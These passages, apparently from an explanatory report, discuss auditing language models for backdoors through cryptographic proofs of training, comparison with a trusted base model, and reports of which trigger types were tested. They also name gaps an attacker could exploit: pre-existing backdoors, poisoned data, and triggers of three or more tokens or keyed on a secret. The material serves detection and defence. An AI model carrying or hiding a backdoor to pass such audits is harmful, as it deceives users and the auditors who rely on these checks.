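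A cryptographic proof that a model was trained honestly rules out doctored random numbers only if it also covers where those numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove it drew them correctly, or several servers could generate them together. The last option is secure if at least one server is honest.

Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The customer must also specify the whole training procedure in advance, which suits a bank that only needs computing power but not one that hires Snoogle for its expertise. Even a verified training run installs the backdoor if the data is poisoned.

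**A trusted reference model.** With a trusted copy of the base model, an auditor can use all the comparison methods that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested. Preparing the tools that translate internal directions into words takes the most resources, but this has to happen only once for each base model. The comparison shows only what changed after the base model was released, so it would miss a backdoor that was already there. It also can't be used on a model trained from scratch, which has no base model. An auditor also needs control models to distinguish a backdoor from harmless fine-tuning on similar prompts, and training these requires a reasonable guess about the suspect model's training data.

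An auditor can publish the types of trigger tested instead of just a pass or a total number of prompts. For example, a report might state that the tests included every single token, every year from 2000 to 2049 and 3 million ordinary requests, but no conjunctions of more than two tokens and no triggers that depend on a secret key. Testing every pair of tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 2.5 billion prompts, or about 29 days at a thousand per second. Testing every sequence of three would take almost 4,000 years at the same rate, so exhaustive testing has to stop at pairs. The report should also give the false alarm rate on clean models and the chance that the grader misses the triggered behaviour.

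Such a report takes little work to write once the tests are complete, but attackers can learn from it which triggers to avoid. An auditor could share some details only with the model's users or a regulator. Even a complete list covers only the types of trigger the auditor thought to test.
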